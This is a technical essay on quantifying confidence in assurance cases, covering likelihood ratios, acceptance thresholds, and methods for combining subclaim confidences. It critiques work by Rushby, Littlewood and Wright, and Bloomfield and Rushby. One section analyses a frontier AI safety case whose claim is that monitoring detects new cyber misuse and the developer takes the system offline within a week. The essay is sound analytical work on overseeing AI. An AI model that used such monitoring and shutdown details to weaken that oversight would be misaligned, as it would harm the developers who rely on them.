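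Changing this one entry multiplies the ratio by 2.4 but raises the posterior by only 0.3 percentage points. The probability that the system is incorrect falls from 0.51% to 0.21%, also by a factor of 2.4, which could matter a great deal for a critical system. A reader who saw only the two posteriors would probably think the difference was unimportant.

The entry is also hard to judge because it is the chance that a bad oracle passes an incorrect system, which depends on why each is wrong. If the same misreading of a requirement caused both faults, the oracle might accept every wrong answer. The entry would then be 1, and the ratio would fall to 2.6. If the faults are unrelated, 30% may be reasonable. In the published results, reviewing the specification raises the ratio from 3.0 to 7.5. Correcting the entry to 30% raises the ratio almost as much, without any new evidence.

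Rushby "plucked from the air" all these probabilities, and the discrepancy supports his view that the exercise is valuable because it lets people try out different ones. The conclusion that a good review makes the tests more informative is fairly robust, since it holds with either entry. But whether the tests pass a threshold of 5 without the review depends on which entry is right.

### When a second leg helps

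Rushby adapted his network from a larger one that also includes formal verification, a mathematical check that the system meets its specification. Littlewood and Wright (2007) used the larger network in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* to study how much each of two legs of evidence adds to the other. The claim being assessed is that a system fails on at most one demand in 1,000. One leg is a series of tests without a failure, which depends on the oracle, and the other is a successful verification, which depends on the specification. They cautiously assume that a bad oracle reports every test as passed and that verification always succeeds when the specification is wrong.

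In one example, either leg alone leaves a doubt of about 0.12, while the two together reduce it to 0.045. This apparently strong argument for using both legs relies on an odd belief about the oracle. According to the printed probabilities, the oracle has a 38% chance of being correct if the specification is correct and a 71% chance if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright give the covariance between the oracle's correctness and the specification's correctness as 0.075, but the printed probabilities imply −0.075.

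The sign matters, as a recalculation with the other inputs unchanged shows:

| Relation between oracle and specification | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors tend not to occur together (as printed) | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.045 |
| Independent | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.069 |
| Errors tend to occur together | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.091 |

Positive covariance is the more natural assumption when people derive the oracle from the specification. Under that assumption, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the remaining doubt. Another example in the paper does have a positive covariance, and its second leg removes even less. Testing alone leaves a doubt of 0.074, and adding verification reduces it only to 0.062.

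### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which successful tests or verification made the claim less probable. In one, an expert is 99.6% confident at first that the system meets its target. After 17,921 tests without a failure, that confidence falls to 66.8%.

The expert's other beliefs explain the fall. If the specification was correct, the expert expected the system to fail about four times in 10,000 demands, well within the target, and so about seven times during the tests. As in the reactor example, a record too good even for a sound system points to faulty testing, and the probability of a bad oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. In this example, a bad oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, and the expert thinks a system built to a wrong specification would fail about a third of the time. The record is about 120 times as probable if the claim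 is false as if it is true.

Successful verification can do similar damage when it follows successful tests:

| | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 80.01% |
| After verification alone | 96.59% |
| After 10,006 successful tests alone | 99.96% |
| After both | 96.71% |

Each leg supports the claim by itself, but adding verification to the tests multiplies the remaining doubt by almost 90. The likelihood ratio of verification is about 7 on its own, but about 1/91 once the tests have succeeded.

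Successful verification has two opposite effects in this example. If the specification is correct, only a perfect system is likely to pass, so success removes most of the initial 20% doubt about whether the system fails too often. But the expert thought a perfect system very unlikely, so verification had less than a 1% chance of success if the specification was correct, whereas it was certain to succeed if the specification was wrong. Success therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to about 4%. Without the tests, the first effect is much larger. After the tests, almost none of the initial doubt remains, so the second effect is larger.

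In a third example, the expert's confidence is 70.8% after almost 20,000 successful tests alone and 67.0% after successful verification alone. With both, it is still 67.0%, so the tests make practically no difference once verification has succeeded.

These results depend on the claim as well as the evidence. In Littlewood and Wright's model, successful tests cannot lower confidence in the claim that the system never fails, because a perfect system always passes them and no counterclaim can make the record more probable. If the claim allows occasional failures, a perfect record can be less probable under the claim than under the counterclaim, which lowers confidence in the claim.

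Littlewood and Wright found the examples by searching numerically for beliefs that would produce them, and they concede that some of these beliefs look unrealistic. Their cautious assumptions may also exaggerate the effect, since a real verification would sometimes fail against a wrong specification. They take no position on how often such cases arise when experts assess real systems. But the results surprised them even though they had built the model, and they warn that someone who only entered numbers into a software tool might never notice the cause.

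Rushby's 2017 rule is to weigh dependent items together in one evidential step and to give independent items separate subclaims, which the argument combines higher up. He allows an exception for extremely high-quality software, where testing and verification might each examine a different part of the few remaining ways to fail. The example with 10,006 tests is a reason to be careful with this exception, because its expert was 99.97% sure that the specification was correct and the remaining doubt still determined what verification was worth. Before treating two legs as independent, an assessor should ask how probable both successes would be if the specification were wrong, and compare that with their probability if the system were merely good enough.

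## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, and what to pass up the argument

After the coverage tests and static analysis, the probability that the software has no unreachable code was 0.993. If an assessor judges the evidence weighty enough, the useful claim becomes a premise of the deductive argument in Assurance 2.0. The deduction then proceeds as if the claim were true, without accounting for the remaining 0.7% of doubt.

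Doubts this small can add up. If an argument rests on 50 accepted claims, each true with probability 0.99 and independent of the others, the chance that all 50 are true is only 61%. Assessors therefore need a standard for accepting each claim and a way to track the doubt they set aside when they accept it.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest finding thresholds by numerical experiment. An assessor could, for example, enter figures for several past test campaigns and see what score separates the convincing ones from the rest. This would make the assessor's judgements more consistent, but it can't correct them if they were already too lenient. Bloomfield and Rushby also advise against using a threshold as a rigid criterion and do not propose a value. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests this is because the right value depends on how critical the system is.

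### Published bands for likelihood ratios

Statisticians have published values that a team could borrow. Harold Jeffreys, in his *Theory of Probability*, divided likelihood ratios into bands at half powers of ten, roughly 3.2, 10, 32 and 100. Richard Royall's values of 8 and 32 come from drawing balls from an urn that contains either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black. Three white balls in a row, with replacement, favour the all-white urn by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and five favour it by 32. Together with the European forensic guideline, these give three descriptions of the same ratio:

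| Likelihood ratio | Jeffreys | Royall | Forensic guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Substantial | Fairly strong | Weak |
| 20 | Strong | Fairly strong | Moderate |
| 50 | Very strong | Strong | Moderate |
| 200 | Decisive | Strong | Moderately strong |

The coverage tests have a ratio of 9, which could be anything from weak to fairly strong evidence, depending on which of the three scales is used. None of the scales accounts for the claim's prior probability or the consequences if it is false. Their bands are useful for describing evidence, but a safety threshold needs a justification based on those consequences.

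### What a threshold assumes

Suppose that accepting a false claim costs *a* and rejecting a true one costs *r*. The expected cost of accepting the claim is P(not-C|E) × a, and the expected cost of rejecting it is P(C|E) × r. Accepting is cheaper when:

P(C|E) / P(not-C|E) > a / r

The left side is the posterior odds, so dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the threshold for the likelihood ratio:

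likelihood ratio > (a / r) / prior odds

If accepting a false claim is 1,000 times as costly as rejecting a true one, the threshold depends on the prior as follows:

| Prior | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 10.1 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1.001 |

In every row, the posterior has to exceed 0.999. The costs therefore set a threshold for the posterior, and a single threshold for the likelihood ratio makes sense only if every claim has the same prior. With these costs, a team that requires a ratio of 10 for every claim is in effect assuming that each has a prior of about 0.99. A claim with a prior of 0.5 that just met this requirement would have a posterior of 0.91, far below the required 0.999.

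The last row shows a weakness in relying on costs alone. An optimist with a prior of 0.999 needs almost no evidence, which is the problem that led Rushby to prefer measures of support. A team can address this by requiring both posterior odds high enough for the costs and a minimum likelihood ratio, which ensures that the evidence contributed something. The minimum ratio also limits how many false claims get through when a prior is too high.

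The costs are hard to estimate for a single claim deep inside an argument. Suppose an accident costs £1 billion, and rejecting a true claim costs £100,000 in extra testing. If unreachable code has a 10% chance of causing an accident, accepting the false claim has an expected cost of £100 million, and the ratio of costs is 1,000. If the chance is 1%, the ratio is 100, and the likelihood ratio needed at prior odds of 9 falls from 111 to 11. Few engineers could say which of these chances is right. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumptions a proposed threshold depends on.

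### Graded assurance levels

Safety standards require less evidence when less is at stake. DO-178C has five levels for aircraft software, from A for the most critical to E for the least, and IEC 61508 has four. Bloomfield and Rushby would similarly allow a lower threshold for less critical systems. For example, developers might test to branch coverage, which is less demanding than MC/DC. The argument would still have to be logically sound, but everyone would know that it justified less confidence.

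The threshold is lower when a false claim would do less harm, but less careful development may also lower the prior. Suppose accepting a false claim does 1,000 times as much harm as rejecting a true one for a Level A component, and 10 times as much for a Level D component. If careful development gives the Level A claim prior odds of 99, its evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 10. If the Level D team worked less carefully and its claim starts at even odds, its evidence also needs a likelihood ratio of 10. The Level D team therefore can't use the lower level to justify both less careful development and weaker evidence.

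Where a standard exists, the committee that wrote it has already largely decided how much assurance is enough. *Assessing confidence* points out that the most advanced AI systems have no comparable standard, so their developers have to decide this for themselves.

### How a threshold can be gamed

The coverage tests would narrowly miss a required ratio of 10, but a team could raise their ratio from 9 to 10 by lowering P(E|not-C) from 0.1 to 0.09. Nobody can judge such a probability finely enough to object. If the threshold depends on the losses from a wrong decision, raising the prior works just as well, since a change from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the required ratio from 111 to about 10. A team could also leave out unsuccessful checks, or join two claims that would each have failed the threshold separately.

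Confirmation bias can have the same effect without any dishonesty. To counter it, *Assessing confidence* recommends appointing challengers, first from elsewhere in the organisation and then from outside it, to look for flaws. Such a challenger would be a good person to estimate P(E|not-C).

A flexible threshold gives developers less reason to adjust their probabilities, but it lets them adjust the threshold instead. The team should therefore write down the threshold, the prior and the assumed costs before running the tests. If it later accepts evidence that falls short of the threshold, it should record why. A reviewer can then see that the tests scored 9 against a threshold of 10, rather than only that the evidence was accepted.

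### Handing the posterior to the argument

Once an item of evidence has passed this examination, Bloomfield and Rushby stop using the confirmation measure. The confidence they carry up the argument is the posterior, multiplied by confidence in the side-claim:

confidence in useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in side-claim

The posterior for the coverage tests alone is 0.973. If the assessor is 90% confident that the team measured coverage on the object code, the figure to pass up the argument is 0.973 × 0.9 = 0.876.

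This product is lower than the probability that the software has no unreachable code, because it counts only the cases in which the argument works. If the team measured coverage on the source code by mistake, the tests may be worthless, but the software may still have no unreachable code. If the assessor would return to the prior of 0.8 in that case, the overall probability of the claim is 0.973 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.956. The product is therefore better read as confidence that the argument establishes the claim.

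The assessor also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. The earlier list of rivals included a compiler-added branch that the team missed because it measured coverage on the source code. If P(E|not-C) already includes that possibility, the posterior does too, and multiplying the posterior by the probability of the side-claim deducts it again. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby allow an assessor to judge the evidence and its side-claim together, or to judge them separately and combine the results. The assessor should record which method they used.

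The likelihood ratio is not passed up the argument with the posterior, so at higher levels a claim with strong evidence can look the same as one with a high prior. Recording the ratio next to the posterior lets a later reviewer tell them apart.

### Combining confidence in several subclaims

Until 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby offered two ways to calculate confidence in a parent claim. One was to multiply the confidences in its subclaims and side-claim. The other was to add up the doubts about them and subtract the total from 1, which gives a lower limit on confidence no matter how the subclaims depend on each other.

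Both methods produce very low figures for large arguments. Suppose a parent claim has three subclaims and a side-claim, each with confidence 0.99. Their product is 0.96. If each of those four claims has four similar claims below it, and so on for four levels, the product at the top is only 0.08, and the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0. The result depends only on the figures at the bottom, not on how the argument connects them, so a more thorough case with more evidence can easily end up with less confidence than a careless one.

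The low figures also made the method hard to use with conservative Bayesian inference, which needs a prior confidence above about 0.9 to give useful predictions for aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby conceded in 2022 that their calculations might not easily reach that level, and expected people to make the final judgement holistically.

In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. They now choose the calculation according to how the subclaims remove doubts about the parent claim. Their example has three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

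| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, using conditional confidences | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| One covers everything the others cover | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
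| Each independently removes the same kinds of doubt | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The doubt about the parent ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150, so the choice of row can easily matter more than any of the confidences. The choice is a judgement about the argument, and a reviewer should examine it at least as closely as the numbers.

The last row applies to diverse evidence, such as testing and static analysis. If testing gives 95% confidence that there is no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%, the doubts multiply to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which leaves 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose 90% confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent, which reduces the result to 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is doubtful. But 89.5% is less than the 95% from testing alone, so by this calculation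 adding static analysis lowers confidence. Even if the two methods overlapped completely, the assessor would still have the 95% from testing. Allowing for that gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

Multiplying doubts also counts the prior twice when the confidences are posteriors for the same claim, because each posterior already includes it. With a prior of 0.8, coverage tests with a likelihood ratio of 9 leave a doubt of 1/37 on their own, and static analysis with a ratio of 4 leaves 1/17. The product of these doubts is 0.0016. Bayes' theorem gives odds of 4 × 9 × 4 = 144 and a doubt of 0.0069, more than four times as large. Two worthless checks with a ratio of 1 would each leave the probability at 0.8, but multiplying their doubts would raise it to 0.96.

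Vetting the evidence first would exclude the worthless checks, but evidence that passes would still be double counted. It is safer to combine the likelihood ratios of all the evidence for a claim, allowing for any dependence between pieces of evidence, and then calculate a single posterior to pass up the argument.

### An AI system that must go offline within a week

*Assessing confidence* applied the older methods to part of a safety case about the misuse of an AI system for cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

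| Subclaim | Posterior | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives a confidence of 0.22. Summing the doubts gives a confidence of 0, because 0.52, 0.19 and 0.44 add up to more than 1. The paper's result is lower than 0.22 because it includes a further side-claim, that no delays occur between the three stages. A confidence of 0.8 in this side-claim reduces the product to 0.17.

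Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example in 2025, leaving out the further side-claim. They argued that the product is exactly right here because each stage depends on the ones before it. They also described 48%, 81% and 56% as estimates, although nobody had elicited them. *Assessing confidence* assumed the values in the two middle columns for illustration, and its panel of language models estimated only how likely various defeaters were. The example therefore shows how the methods behave, but not how quickly any real developer would respond.

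Even with well-founded figures, the product would not be the exact probability of the claim about seven days, because it gives the probability that every stage meets its own deadline. The developer could miss a stage's deadline and still finish in time, for example if detection took two days and the update took three. The probability of the parent claim is therefore at least as high as the product, and possibly much higher.

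Either method would give 95% confidence in this claim only if all seven inputs were about 99.3%. Seven answers of "very confident", which means 99% on the six-word scale, multiply to only 93%. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone could justify such high figures for claims about what people will decide under pressure.

The numbers may be more useful for comparisons. In the paper's example, refuting the objection that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks raises the product from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the objection that executives might resist a shutdown raises it only to 0.20. A team with limited time could start with the first. Since these figures are also hypothetical, the team should check that the first objection still matters more when the figures are changed within reason.

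The figure at the top can also feed into an estimate of risk, by a rule that Bloomfield and Rushby call chain of confidence:

risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if it is wrong

Suppose a system would fail on 1 demand in 10,000 if its safety argument is right and on 1 in 100 if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall chance of failure on a demand is about 6 in 10,000, and more than four fifths of that comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Here, finding out how often the system could fail if the argument is wrong may be more useful than slightly raising confidence in the argument.

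### Graydon and Holloway's tests

In a NASA study published in 2016 and again in 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. They took examples from the papers that proposed the methods, varied the inputs, and looked for implausible results. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway found such results for all 12 methods.

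In one example, the safety of a system depended on eliminating every hazard on a list. Raising confidence in the list's completeness from 85% to 99.9% raised confidence in safety only from 89.5% to 90.0%. Lowering confidence in completeness to 0.01% still left confidence in safety at 86.4%, although an incomplete list should have undermined the whole argument. Other examples had about 20 subclaims, one with very low confidence and the rest with high confidence. Confidence in the parent claim stayed high because the strong subclaims outweighed the weak one.

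Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject both arguments before calculating anything, because a logically sound argument can't contain a subclaim or side-claim that nobody believes. If someone did calculate, multiplying by the side-claim would give 76.5%, 89.9% and 0.009% for the three versions of the hazard example, which are much more sensible.

This reply works for a confidence of 0.01% but is less convincing for moderately weak claims. Bloomfield and Rushby leave open the threshold for accepting a subclaim, so logic may or may not exclude one at 70%. If that subclaim is accepted and 19 others have confidences of 99%, the average is 97.6%, and readers can see the weak one only if they look at the individual figures.

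Graydon and Holloway also objected that the result can depend on how finely someone divides the argument. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and say that confidence in each smaller part would be lower, as it would be for a tenth of a test campaign. Their own formula for weighted averages is a better answer. If the first subclaim covers half the risk, each of its ten parts covers a twentieth, and the weighted average stays at 72.5%.

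The reply concerns only how confidence moves up an argument, which is the question Graydon and Holloway's examples raise. It does not show that assessors accept the right evidence when they use likelihood ratios or any other confirmation measure. Avoiding those examples also does not show that the new method always gives sensible results. The calculation in which static analysis lowered confidence from 95% to 89.5% comes from the same report as the reply.

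### Other ways to grade confidence

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, grade a claim by how many of its defeaters the team has identified and eliminated. They call this Baconian probability because it builds on Bacon's eliminative approach. The team needs no prior or likelihoods, and a reviewer can check each elimination. But a simple count treats all defeaters alike. In the earlier example with three rivals to the claim about unreachable code, eliminating the rival that had a 0.90 share of the counterclaim before the tests would improve the count by the same amount as eliminating the one that had 0.04.

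Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For example, an assessor might assign 0.7 to "no unreachable code", 0.1 to "some unreachable code" and 0.2 to "either". Belief in the claim is then 0.7, and its plausibility, which includes the uncommitted part, is 0.9. The gap between the two shows a reader how much the assessor does not know, which a single posterior of 0.8 would not show.

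The difficulty is combining beliefs from different sources. In a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting combinations and assigns 100% belief to the tumour. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of alternatives as a sign that the details remain unsettled. They accept that such methods could plausibly be used to evaluate evidence, but consider them unsuitable for the logical steps above it.

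Hafver and colleagues don't use numbers. They call a claim true or false only if the evidence points consistently in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and both its source and the methods behind it are trustworthy. A claim that doesn't meet these conditions is uncertain unless the team can reasonably assume it and has a reliable way to enforce or monitor it. In their example, a machine-learning tool finds cracks in photographs as well as experts do. But experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, and this one unresolved doubt makes the top claim uncertain. The scheme prevents strong evidence elsewhere from hiding a weak point, but it can't show whether an argument is close to acceptable or far from it. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested it on real cases.

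### Evidence that the measures improve assessments

Graydon and Holloway criticised the proponents of the 12 methods for illustrating these methods with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. The same criticism applies to confirmation measures. Neither Bloomfield and Rushby nor *Assessing confidence* reports a trial in which assessors who used the measures made better decisions than assessors who did not.

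The closest thing to a field test is the review of Google DeepMind's safety case. The two reviewers who used confirmation theory found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". *Assessing confidence* similarly concludes that producing estimates can improve a safety case, although the estimates are hard to obtain. Its evidence comes from applying the method to a template with invented details. In the interview study it cites, at most two of the 19 practitioners named Assurance 2.0 as a way they gain confidence in a case.

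The paper's best example of a review finding a real danger involves no confirmation measures. External reviewers found that a missile defence system was vulnerable to inadvertent launch. Someone involved in the review credited this partly to the reviewers' different mindset, because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe. Asking for P(E|not-C) may encourage the same mindset, but a written list of rivals might do so just as well without numbers.

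A trial could separate the effect of listing rivals to each claim from the effect of estimating likelihood ratios. Researchers could plant known flaws in some of a set of assurance cases and give the whole set to three groups of assessors. One group would review the cases as usual, another would also list rivals, and the third would list rivals and estimate likelihood ratios. If the last two groups found equally many flaws and made equally good decisions, the benefit would come from listing rivals. Estimating the ratios would be worthwhile only if the third group rejected more of the flawed cases than the second without also rejecting more of the sound ones.
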